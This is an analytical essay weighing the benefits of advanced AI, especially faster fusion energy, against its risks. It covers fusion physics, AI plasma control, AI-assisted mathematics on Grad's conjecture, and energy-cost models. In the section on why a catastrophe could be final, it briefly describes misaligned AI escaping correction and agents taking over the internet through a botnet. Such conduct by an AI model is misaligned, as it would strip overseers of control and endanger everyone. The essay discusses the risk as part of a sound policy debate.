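# Do fusion energy and other scientific gains justify the risks of building advanced AI?

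## The argument and what it has to show

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including scientific research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies trying to build it. Their leaders say it could cure most major diseases and help make fusion power practical, but they also say it could go catastrophically wrong. People disagree sharply over whether the gains are worth the danger.

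The companies use different names for the goal. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, speaks of artificial general intelligence, a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. He now expects it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI", which *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or serves one field. The standard example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.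 It won its makers a Nobel Prize, but a 2025 TIME profile of Hassabis described it as "almost hopelessly narrow" by the industry's standards.

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the worry about it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Some people, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a stricter standard. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* calls for a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. A system could do exactly what its developers intended and still fail that standard if they intended the wrong thing.

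### Fusion in brief

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, as the sun does. Today's nuclear power stations instead use fission, which splits heavy uranium nuclei. Most fusion projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei get close enough, they merge into helium and release a neutron. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Demystifying Nuclear Fusion* explains that the products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and that the missing mass becomes energy according to Einstein's formula E = mc². The deuterium comes from seawater, and lithium can supply the tritium. The reaction emits no carbon, and IEEE's *Fusion Reactors* describes fusion as a near-inexhaustible clean source of energy.

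Nuclei repel each other. To overcome this, engineers heat the fuel to more than 100 million degrees Celsius, at which point it is a plasma, a gas so hot that the electrons have separated from the nuclei. No solid wall survives contact with the plasma, so most designs hold it in a magnetic field. A tokamak confines it in the shape of a donut, according to the US Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Tokamaks*. Part of the field comes from a current of millions of amperes running through the plasma, and that current can become unstable within milliseconds. A stellarator doesn't need this current because external coils produce the whole twisting field. This makes the plasma more stable but the machine harder to build. The department's *DOE Explains...Stellarators* describes large coils that manufacturers have to wind with millimetre precision. Another approach, inertial confinement, uses lasers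 or other drivers to crush a small pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart.

"Net energy gain" is an ambiguous term. Physicists usually mean that the fuel releases more fusion energy than the heating put in. They call the ratio of the two Q. At a Q of 1 they are equal, and at a Q of 10, IEEE's example, the fuel produces ten units of fusion power for each unit of heating. A burning plasma, in which fusion heats the fuel more than the outside heaters do, requires a Q above 5, because only about a fifth of the fusion energy stays with the helium and the neutrons carry off the rest. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a US laser laboratory, got 3.15 megajoules out of 2.05 megajoules put in, a Q of about 1.5. The Daily Upside's *Will Power-Hungry AI Be the Catalyst for a Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough?* uses this result as its example of net gain.

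A power station has to do much better, because it must run its own magnets or lasers, pumps and cooling, and it loses energy in turning heat into electricity. The lasers used in 2022 drew far more electrical energy than they delivered to the pellet. No fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than it consumed, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting from September 2026. A station must also sell its power at a price customers will pay, which is harder still.

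### What Altman, Hassabis and others have said

Sam Altman's early remarks about AI and fusion were fairly modest. In May 2023 he told a conference audience that an AI good at materials science could probably get people to fusion "a little bit faster" (Mollman, 2023, *Sam Altman is plowing ahead with nuclear fusion*). Eight months later, at Davos, he said that future AI would itself need an energy breakthrough, such as fusion or cheaper solar power and storage (Reuters, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough*). The two remarks are compatible only if a less advanced AI helps to achieve fusion, since an AI that can't be built until fusion arrives can't help to develop it.

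Altman made the bolder statement at the Technical University of Berlin on 7 February 2025. He argued that using even gigawatts of electricity would be worthwhile "if we can use AI to discover how to do efficient cheap fusion" and then quickly replace the world's carbon-burning power stations. PPC Land's *OpenAI CEO defends AI energy consumption for climate solutions* has the fullest quotation. Altman was defending AI's power consumption, so his statement is no evidence that he would accept a risk of extinction for the same benefit.

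Hassabis lists fusion among several gains he hopes for from AI. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), he looked ten or more years ahead and hoped for cures for perhaps all diseases and for new energy sources, "whether that's fusion or optimal batteries". Lichtenberg's *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (2026) reports that by February 2026 he was predicting "radical abundance" and a golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years, with new materials opening the way to fusion or solar breakthroughs. His company's actual fusion work is more modest, and nearly all of it uses narrow AI. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak called SPARC. The AI simulates the plasma, searches for good operating settings and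 learns to steer the magnets.

The earliest dates for fusion power come from Chris Wright, the US energy secretary. He told the BBC in September 2025 that with AI's help people would know several ways to harness fusion within five years, and that it would be on the grid in eight to 15 years. Rowlatt's *US energy chief tells BBC nuclear fusion will soon power the world* adds that most scientists think commercial plants are still a long way off.

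Some of the optimists have money in both technologies. Google has invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Altman backed the fusion company Helion. He left its board as it explored a partnership with OpenAI but said he would keep a financial interest, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman quit Helion’s board amid partnership plans*. The optimists may still be right about fusion, but their investments are a reason to want evidence from other people.

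### Five claims

None of these remarks amounts to a full case for accepting the danger. A full case would go roughly like this. People die every day of diseases that research will one day cure, and the world keeps burning coal and gas because nothing better is available at the same price. Research is slow because capable researchers are scarce. Advanced AI would supply millions of them, and a decade of discovery might then take a year. No safer approach would achieve as much as quickly. Disaster is possible, but the odds are tolerable, as they can be for a patient facing risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, a comparison the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws. People will also die if we wait, so whoever is able to build advanced AI should go ahead.

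This reasoning rests on five claims, each of which could be false while the others are true:

1. The gain is large.
2. Advanced AI brings the gain forward by some number of years.
3. Nobody could have the gain as soon by safer means.
4. The probability of catastrophe is below some level.
5. Someone is entitled to accept that probability for everyone.

A large gain does little by itself to justify building advanced AI. The argument should count only the counterfactual gain, the part that would come later or not at all without advanced AI. Suppose cheap fusion would arrive in 2060 without advanced AI and in 2045 with it. The benefit of advanced AI would then be 15 extra years of cheap fusion, not all the fusion power that anyone will ever use. If narrow AI and more funding could deliver cheap fusion by 2050, the benefit to weigh against the risk would shrink to five years.

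Hassabis's own remarks support both sides of the argument. In Dublin in October 2026, he said that in experimental science "you still need real-world loops", because an AI can propose a hypothesis but somebody has to run the experiment and gather the data (Cybernews, *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*). That limits how many years faster thinking can save. On whether there are safer ways to get the same benefits, he told TIME that he does not expect collective action on climate to come together quickly, so the solution has to come from better technology. Yet in a podcast in April 2026 he said that, if the choice had been his, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer, done "more things like AlphaFold" and maybe cured cancer that way. Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA* treats this as a confession of regret about the chatbot race. His remark also implies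 that narrow AI might have delivered one of the largest benefits, and he is one of the people best placed to judge.

The claim about probability depends on what modellers call a risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a given model still favours going ahead. The cutoff varies with the size of the counterfactual gain, so nobody can say that a 1% or 10% risk is acceptable without first saying what would be gained by taking it. The risk of going ahead also has to be compared with the risk that would remain under the alternative. A delay may lower the risk a great deal if it gives researchers time to solve alignment, but it may not lower it at all if somebody more careless takes over the project.

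Entitlement is a different sort of problem, because no measurement settles it. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Within days Altman told Fortune's editor that no gamble with humanity is OK, and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop development (Shontell, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, 2026). Taken literally, his rejection of any gamble rules out the trade however large the benefits, so he could justify building advanced AI only by first showing that the risk is negligible. In February he had already rejected a related bargain, saying that some people want "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer", which he thought nobody should accept (CIOL, *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028*, 2026).

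### Building slowly, or not at all

Dario Amodei accepts the hopeful half of the case almost entirely. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and the timing matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) argues that the choice is also about how fast to build. He writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while "building it too fast is reckless". He therefore proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks that an extra year or two, if well used, could greatly reduce the risk. The point about authoritarian powers should be considered separately, because it is an argument about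 rivals and would be just as strong if fusion turned out to be worthless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built in haste would kill everyone, reject the trade, though they would think it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. Their objection, which Yudkowsky sets out in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, is that "now or never" is a false choice, since people can take the time to do the job properly and get the benefits later. For people who are ill today, they recommend ordinary biomedical research, narrow AI and preserving patients' brains until medicine can revive them. They also point out that nobody has asked the sick or their families whether they want those families put in danger for the sake of a cure.

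How much of this argument is sound depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. If that is almost certain, the sick lose almost nothing from a delay, because they would have died anyway. If the risk is one in a hundred, some of the people who die during the delay would probably have lived without it. Brain preservation can't be counted on to save them, since nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain. The points about consent and narrow AI are stronger, because neither requires extinction to be nearly certain.

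### Three kinds of gain

Fusion and a cancer cure tend to appear in the same sentence, but they are different goods, and later evidence treats them differently.

Cheap energy mostly means more consumption. Altman told his 2023 audience that intelligence and energy were the two most important inputs in the economy, and that a collapse in the price of both would lead to a "super different place". Economists assume that each further unit of consumption adds less to wellbeing, which they call diminishing marginal utility. A household that can already heat its home gets less from another kilowatt-hour than one that can't. So there may be a limit to how much danger the wealth from fusion can justify, however great that wealth is.

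Medicine offers longer life, and the same limit doesn't obviously apply to it, since an added decade of healthy life may be worth about as much to someone as the decade before. The added years also go to people who would otherwise be dead, which is why the most forceful versions of the argument focus on disease and ageing rather than electricity.

Another category of benefit is protection from other dangers. CzechCrunch's *Má Nobelovku za chemii, fandí Liverpoolu* quotes a CNBC interview in which Hassabis listed the climate crisis, hunger, water shortages, disease and ageing populations, and said that he would be worried for society if no technology like AI were on the way. The background risk consists of the deaths and disasters that continue while advanced AI is not built. If advanced AI lowered the part of that risk that threatens civilisation as a whole, the gain could be compared directly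 with the danger of building it, because both are chances of ruin. Fusion fits this category to a small extent, as well as the first, because it could help with the climate, but it would have to arrive in time and it competes with other low-carbon sources.

### Why a catastrophe could be final

People usually make a technology safe by fixing it after it fails. When a plant fails, investigators find out why, and the next plant is better. This would not work after extinction, because nobody would be left to investigate, or after a loss of control, because people could no longer change the design. In TechRadar's *We can't get it back*, Altman describes people ceding the future, on purpose or by accident, to systems far more capable than they are.

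The process needn't be violent. People may hand over more decisions because the systems make them well, build the systems into essential services, and discover that their aims are wrong only when switching them off is no longer practical. Software also copies itself easily. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would fall well short of an existential catastrophe, but it shows how an error could outlast the attempt to correct it.

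The loss from delaying fusion, by contrast, is temporary. If the first commercial plant opens in 2060 instead of 2045, the world has 15 more years of more expensive or dirtier energy, and then it gets fusion. Delayed medicine is a harder case, because the patients who die during those 15 years are also lost permanently.

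## Fusion experiments: what AI has sped up and what it has not

How much fusion people would lose by building AI more slowly depends on how many years AI can take off the route to a power plant. That route has roughly eight parts:

- theory, which establishes what kinds of magnetic field can hold a plasma at all
- simulation of how a particular plasma will behave
- design of the machine
- control of the plasma while the machine runs
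- tests of the materials that will surround it
- supply of tritium fuel
- construction
- licensing

Researchers make serious use of AI in theory, simulation and plasma control, and have begun using it in work on materials. At least one company says it used AI to choose its machine design. AI has so far made little visible difference to fuel supply, construction or licensing.

### Steering the plasma

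A tokamak's magnets need constant adjustment to keep the plasma in place. Engineers normally write separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and they have to redo much of the work when physicists want to try a new shape. A team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne replaced these controllers with a single neural network (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022, *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*). They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. All the trial and error took place in a simulator, where mistakes could not damage the tokamak.

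The team then connected the trained network to TCV, a small research tokamak in Lausanne, without further training. The network read about 90 magnetic measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes on request and kept the plasma's edge within about a centimetre of its target. It also held two plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. Controlling the plasma this way saves engineers time and lets physicists test shapes they might otherwise skip. It doesn't bring TCV closer to net energy, because the machine is far too small and its pulses last a few seconds at most.

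Two years later another group used a similar method against tearing instabilities, which break up the plasma's magnetic surfaces and let heat escape. These instabilities are the leading cause of disruptions, in which the plasma collapses and dumps its energy into the machine. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, worked on DIII-D in San Diego, the largest magnetic fusion facility in the United States. They first trained a neural network on records of earlier DIII-D experiments to estimate how likely a tear was in the next moments. They then used that network to train a second one to adjust the heating beams and the plasma's shape. The second network was rewarded for high pressure only while the estimated risk of a tear stayed below a set threshold.

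In the experiments, the controller kept the risk of tearing below the threshold even in conditions that favour it, and the plasma still performed well. Operators find that hard to do with settings they fix in advance. But the demonstration covered a few runs on one machine, and the method depended on years of data from it.

A new tokamak has no past data, so it matters how far a learned model can extrapolate. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) tested this for the ramp-down, the risky period when operators shut the plasma off. They combined physical equations with a neural network and trained the model on 311 pulses, only five of which were in the high-performance regime that matters for a reactor. The shutdowns they designed with it did measurably better than the usual ones. They also predicted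 what would happen with 20% more plasma current than the baseline, and the experiment then confirmed the prediction. This is encouraging, but a 20% increase is small compared with the difference between TCV and a power plant.

### Simulation and design

Google DeepMind's partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which began informally in 2021, centres on TORAX, a plasma simulator that DeepMind released in 2024. Researchers used to stitch such simulations together from separate programs in different languages. TORAX runs them as one fast calculation and can include neural networks as components. CFS's *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next* compares the present work to planning a flight, with the AI searching through combinations of fuelling, heating and magnet currents for the SPARC tokamak. Having AI control the tokamak while it runs, the equivalent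 of flying the plane, is still an idea under study. One possible use is to move the plasma's exhaust heat around so that no part of the wall gets too hot.

DeepMind's role is in modelling and operation, as Commercial Fusion's *DeepMind and CFS announce research partnership* points out, and the core design of SPARC, the machine CFS is building, is unchanged. The benefit should come after SPARC is switched on, if its operators need fewer attempts to find good settings.

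Government laboratories want to use AI earlier, while they are still designing plants. On 14 September 2026 the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory signed a declaration of intent to explore linking their supercomputers, Britain's SUNRISE and Princeton's STELLAR-AI. According to UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026), the British government has put £45 million into SUNRISE. Models that learn from one machine often predict badly for another, so the laboratories would train the same models on data from two similar tokamaks, MAST Upgrade in Oxfordshire and NSTX-U in New Jersey. They also hope to build digital twins, virtual copies of the machines on which engineers could test changes. The laboratories aim to shorten the design cycle for future plants.

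Hephaestus Technologies, a start-up founded in London in 2019, makes the boldest claim about AI and design. In an October 2026 press release, *Hephaestus Exits Stealth Having Raised $17.2M to Supply Rare-Earth-Free HTS Superconductors*, the company says that its AI searched the full range of tokamak designs and picked negative triangularity, in which the plasma's usual D shape faces the other way. Physicists in Lausanne had studied that shape for decades, so the search may have saved less time than it seems. The company also says that its AI found new superconducting materials and that it has made them at laboratory scale. The materials would matter more than the design, for reasons explained below, but a press release about a funding round is weak evidence.

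### Grad's conjecture

The AI result in fusion that attracted the most attention answers a 1967 mathematical question about stellarators, whose magnetic field varies around the ring. In contrast, an ideal tokamak is axisymmetric, meaning it looks the same from every direction around its central axis.

A plasma at rest is in equilibrium when the magnetic force balances the push of its pressure everywhere. In suitable units, with B for the magnetic field and p for the pressure, the equations are:

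(∇ × B) × B = ∇p  and  ∇ · B = 0

The left-hand equation is the balance of forces, and the other means that magnetic field lines never begin or end. Together they imply that the pressure is the same along any field line. To confine a plasma, the surfaces of equal pressure should be nested rings, with the highest pressure in the middle.

Axisymmetry reduces this to a two-dimensional problem with many known solutions. Without axisymmetry, every field line that closes on itself after a whole number of turns imposes an extra condition, because the electric current along it must return to its starting value. If the twist of the field varies from surface to surface, there are surfaces with closed lines arbitrarily close to any other surface. The conditions then seem to force the pressure to be flat almost everywhere, and a plasma with flat pressure isn't confined.

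The mathematician Harold Grad therefore wrote in 1967 that a general class of smooth solutions was "very unlikely" to exist. In 1985 he went further, claiming that, apart from certain symmetric exceptions, there were no families of solutions that change smoothly as one adjusts a parameter. Constantin, Drivas and Ginsberg later stated the conjecture precisely, as the claim that any such equilibrium, unless it is isolated, must have mirror, axial or helical symmetry. Dietrich Lortz had proved in 1970 that some solutions lack axisymmetry, but his have mirror symmetry, so they fit the conjecture. His solutions are also useless for confinement because their field lines have no net twist.

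*Counterexamples to Grad's Conjecture* (Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor, September 2026) refuted the conjecture by proving that one can bend known solutions with a straight axis into a closed ring of many identical segments. The three mathematicians set up the problem in July and wrote a detailed plan for the proof. Then GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 filled in technical details, helped with calculations and commented on gaps in the plan. The models also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof runs to more than 130 pages and yields no formula for the field. The field also vanishes along the central axis, where a working stellarator needs it to be strong.

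Soon afterward, *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (2026), by University of Maryland physicist Matt Landreman, gave formulas for two families of solutions in elementary functions. He credits their discovery to GPT-6 Astra Pro, which also drafted parts of the paper, and he confirmed all the equations by hand. AI thus did more of the creative work here than in the earlier proof, where people supplied the strategy.

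The simpler family is easy to follow. It starts from an axisymmetric solution of a type that the Soviet physicist Solov'ev described in 1968. In that solution the tension in the field lines pulls every point back towards the centre in proportion to its distance, four times as strongly in the vertical direction as in the horizontal ones:

(B₀ · ∇)B₀ = −(x, y, 4z)

The next step is to stretch the whole field by a factor of √(1 + ε) along x and shrink it by √(1 − ε) along y, where ε is any number between 0 and 1. Each component of the pull grows or shrinks by the same factor as the distance in that direction, so the rule still holds. A suitable pressure can always balance a pull that follows this rule. The result is an exact solution that is no longer axisymmetric, and it returns smoothly to the round one as ε goes to zero. Checking it takes a few lines, but nobody had found it in 59 years.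 In this family, every field line closes after one trip round the ring. Landreman's other family has a twist that varies from surface to surface, the case that had worried Grad.

Landreman's paper listed several open questions, and he and colleagues at Google DeepMind soon answered two of them. On 7 October, *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (Issan, Citrin and colleagues, 2026) extended both families to fields without stellarator symmetry, the property of looking the same after a half-turn about a horizontal line. The team used Gemini 4, which produced candidate solutions within hours. A TechRadar article, *It's over, AI won* (Udinmwen, 2026), credited Gemini with helping to shatter a 59-year-old theory in a few hours. That gives Gemini too much credit, because the conjecture had already been disproved and Gemini generalised a known counterexample.

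On 6 November, *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (Issan, José and colleagues, 2026) gave formulas for rings with any number of identical segments. Earlier formulas covered at most two segments, while Germany's Wendelstein 7-X stellarator has five and Japan's LHD has ten. A week later, *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group* (de Lacy and Sato, 2026) constructed an equilibrium with no symmetry, which is the sum of an infinite series and has no short formula.

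Exact solutions give engineers a better way to test software. Stellarator designers rely on programs such as VMEC, DESC and SPEC, which approach an equilibrium by reducing the error step by step. A programmer can give one of these programs the boundary and pressure from an exact solution and compare its output with that solution. The October solutions help with a specific weakness in this testing, because stellarator symmetry halves the number of unknowns in these programs, and a test on a symmetric field leaves the other half unchecked.

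Better tests may prevent some expensive mistakes, but they don't remove anything that was delaying a power plant. Engineers designed and built Wendelstein 7-X using approximate solutions while the conjecture was still open. The equations also describe an idealised plasma at rest, without the turbulence and heat loss that largely determine how much fusion power a machine produces. Landreman calls it "reassuring" to know that such equilibria exist in principle, which seems about right. The episode is much better evidence of AI's ability in mathematics than of when fusion will supply electricity.

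### Neutrons, tritium and other obstacles

Fusion scientists usually rank materials at or near the top of their remaining problems. Each neutron from deuterium-tritium fusion carries 14 million electronvolts, several times the energy of a typical fission neutron. Magnetic fields can't stop neutrons, so the neutrons hit the reactor wall, where they knock atoms out of place and create helium inside the metal. This damage can make steel swell and turn brittle. Fission reactors reproduce it only in part, and no existing source makes enough fusion-like neutrons for a full test. Spain is building such a source, IFMIF-DONES, near Granada.

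AI can shorten the list of alloys worth testing, and it may predict damage better once there is more data. But researchers still have to expose samples to neutrons and wait. Years of power plant damage are hard to reproduce in weeks, because metal partly repairs itself between hits and a more intense beam changes the result. Electronics have a similar problem. In October 2026, CFS won $85 million from the US government for work that includes radiation-shielded control electronics, according to Cadena 3's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión*.

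The supply of tritium fuel is another obstacle. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years, and the world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms, mostly from Canadian-type fission reactors. A plant with 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power would burn about 60 kilograms in a year of continuous running, so it would have to make its own. To do this, it would surround the plasma with a blanket containing lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Nobody has yet run a complete blanket on a fusion machine. Software can help design one, but showing that it breeds enough tritium requires a machine that produces large numbers of neutrons.

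Licensing has become easier in some countries, for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion plants more like particle accelerators than fission reactors, which should spare developers some of the long reviews required for fission plants.

### Where the machines stand

| Machine | Goal | Status | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, Massachusetts | Q above 1, with a design that allows more than 10 | About 80% complete in July 2026 | Switch-on in 2027 |
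| ARC, Virginia | 400 megawatts of net electricity | In development | On the grid in the early 2030s |
| ITER, France | 500 megawatts of fusion from 50 of heating, no electricity | Seven of nine main modules in place | Deuterium operation in 2035 |
| Hephaestus reactor | Q above 1 | Small test tokamak finished in 2024 | 2030 |
| Chinese prototype | Industrial prototype | Government aim | 2035 |

SPARC has slipped past the 2025 date that CFS once aimed for. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reported that it would be fully operational in late 2026 or early 2027, and by October 2026 Cadena 3 was reporting that it would be switched on in 2027. In July the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, had no new date, though he thought it was "closing in" (Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). The first run will produce only a test plasma, and net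 energy will come after a series of stronger pulses.

CFS is confident that it will reach net energy. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026), writing for CFS itself, explains that outside reviewers worried mainly about the magnets, which use new high-temperature superconductors. CFS built and tested a large prototype of one type of magnet in 2021 and of another in 2024, and has since tested 13 of the production magnets. This took years of manufacturing and testing, and Shankland does not describe AI as contributing to it.

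ARC is the plant that would sell electricity. In June 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics, which identify uncertainties that only data from SPARC will settle. A serious surprise in SPARC could therefore delay ARC, however quickly anyone can redo the calculations. Helion, which Altman backs, has promised fusion power even sooner. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft from 2028.

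These dates affect how much time advanced AI could save, because none of the companies is waiting for it. If CFS puts ARC on the grid in the early 2030s, advanced AI can't bring the first fusion electricity forward by much. It could still bring forward cheap and widespread fusion, which is where nearly all the economic value lies. If the private schedules slip by a decade or two, as fusion schedules often have, AI could save more time.

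ITER's schedule has slipped by years. When construction began in 2010, first plasma was due in 2018. In 2016 the partners moved that to 2025, and the June 2024 plan schedules deuterium operation for 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The project is now about six months ahead of the 2024 plan, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The ITER Organization credits experience from earlier lifts for the faster pace. On 25 and 26 November, a crew of more than 100 lowered the seventh module into place with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. The module and its lifting gear weighed about 1,400 tonnes. The last two modules are due to go in during the first half of 2027, and workers must then weld all nine into one sealed chamber.

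### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a fusion programme takes 20 years. Computation and design take up eight of them, and the other 12 go on experiments, manufacturing and building. If AI makes the computation and design ten times faster, those eight years shrink to 0.8 and the programme takes 12.8 years:

12 + 8 ÷ 10 = 12.8

The tenfold speed-up in one part of the programme saves 7.2 years, but makes the whole programme only about 1.6 times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up would save less than nine months more, bringing the total to 12.08 years, and even instant computation couldn't bring it below 12. In this example, a moderately capable AI captures most of the saving, which bears on whether narrow systems would be enough.

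The split between eight and 12 years is only an illustration, and design takes up a smaller share of ITER's actual schedule. Design work began in 1988, the partners approved the final design 13 years later in 2001, and deuterium operation is due in 2035, 47 years after the start. Doing the design work ten times faster would save 11.7 years and leave 35.3, a saving of a quarter, compared with 36% in the example. Even that estimate is generous, because the design years included building and testing prototype magnets. Several of the remaining years went on negotiating who would pay and where to build, and others on delays such as the repair of faulty components.

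CFS is a better model for the future because it is smaller and faster. The company began in 2018, so if ARC starts up in 2033, the whole effort will have taken 15 years. How much of that time goes to computation and design is a guess, but if it is four years, speeding up that work tenfold would cut the total to 11.4 years. The real saving would probably be smaller, because CFS designed SPARC while it was developing the magnets, and finishing the design sooner doesn't help if the magnets aren't ready.

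The calculation could be too pessimistic because it assumes that AI speeds up only the thinking, whereas a discovery can shorten the building stage too. High-temperature superconductors did this for SPARC by providing stronger magnets, which allow a much smaller tokamak that is quicker to build. If AI found a cheaper superconductor, as Hephaestus says it has, or a wall material that lasted twice as long, some of the 12 years might be saved as well. Cutting them by a third would save four years on top of the 7.2. Advanced AI might also run factories and construction robots, which would let it speed up almost every part of the programme. No fusion project has yet shown a saving of this kind from AI, so these gains remain a forecast that depends on machines that don't yet exist.

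## Energy models: what earlier fusion would be worth

If AI takes some years off the route to a fusion power plant, the value of those years depends on what people would otherwise use for electricity. Energy researchers estimate it with power-system models. They give a computer program the hourly demand for electricity, the price of each kind of power station, battery and transmission line, and limits such as a cap on carbon emissions. The program works out the cheapest combination that meets demand in every hour. The researchers run it once with fusion among the options and once without, and the difference is the value of fusion:

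value of fusion = cost of the system without fusion − cost of the system with fusion

Energy models compare whole power systems because the price of a unit of electricity leaves out costs elsewhere on the grid. Solar power is very cheap at noon, but a grid that relies on it needs batteries, long transmission lines and backup plants for dark, windless weeks. A firm source, one that can run whenever people need it, reduces that spending, so it can be worth building even if its electricity costs more. Each extra fusion plant saves less than the one before, because the early ones replace the most expensive alternatives. In the models, construction stops when the next plant would cost more than it saves.

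The most important input is the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost per kilowatt of capacity if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay.

### A carbon-free American grid

In *The value of fusion energy to a decarbonized United States electric grid*, Schwartz, Ricks and colleagues (2023) modelled the eastern US grid as it might look in the 2040s with no carbon emissions. Nobody knows what a fusion plant will cost, so the Princeton team fixed the amount of fusion on the grid and calculated the most the plants could cost and still be worth building.

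For 100 gigawatts of fusion, about a tenth of peak demand, the figure was between $2,700 and $7,500 per kilowatt. About half of that range comes from differences between fusion designs, mainly in running costs such as replacing the parts that neutrons wear out. The rest comes from the costs of competing technologies. The team assumed $536 to $686 per kilowatt for large solar farms, $586 to $826 per kilowatt for onshore wind, $4,176 to $9,348 per kilowatt for fission, and $86 to $117 per kilowatt-hour for lithium battery storage.

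Fission is the closest substitute for fusion because it is also firm and carbon-free. In the middle scenario, fusion mainly replaces fission until fusion capacity reaches 100 gigawatts, when no fission is left to replace. After that, a good fusion plant displaces mostly solar, wind and batteries. If all the competitors turn out cheap, fusion plants priced like the one in ARIES-AT, an earlier tokamak design study, don't get built. In the other two scenarios, more than 100 gigawatts of these plants are built.

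Schwartz and colleagues put the net value of fusion to this grid at tens of billions of dollars a year. $30 billion is about 0.1% of current annual US economic output. They also found that adoption is very sensitive to price. In the middle scenario, a cut of $500 per kilowatt raises the amount of fusion worth building from 10 gigawatts to 100, so a modest improvement in design could matter a lot. These prices are targets for developers. Egemen Kolemen, one of the team, said in Princeton Engineering's *Fusion's future in the U.S. could come down to dollars and cents* that they don't claim to know when fusion will arrive.

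### The world economy

*The Role of Fusion Energy in a Decarbonized Electricity System* (Armstrong, Field and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison to the whole world and to the end of the century. The MIT study, which the energy company Eni supported, models the world economy in 18 regions, so it includes the effect of cheaper electricity on the rest of the economy. In its scenarios, the world cuts emissions fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C with or without fusion.

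In the main case, fusion goes on sale in 2035 at about $11,000 per kilowatt. The cost falls to $8,000 by 2050 and $4,300 by 2100. The team also tried other prices:

| Overnight cost in 2050 | Fusion's share of world electricity, 2075 | Share, 2100 | Gain in world output, 2035–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11,300 | 4% | 10% | not reported |
| $8,000 | 15% | 27% | 0.4% |
| $5,600 | 22% | 38% | 0.9% |
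| $2,800 | 30% | 50% | not reported |

If people consume the same share of the extra output as of other output, fusion also raises world consumption by 0.4% in the main case and 0.9% in the case with cheaper fusion. These gains total $68 trillion and $175 trillion over 65 years, but most of them come late. Economists discount later gains to compare them with money today, and at the study's rate of 6% a year, a dollar in 2050 is worth about 22 cents in 2024. The present values of the two totals are $3.6 trillion and $8.7 trillion.

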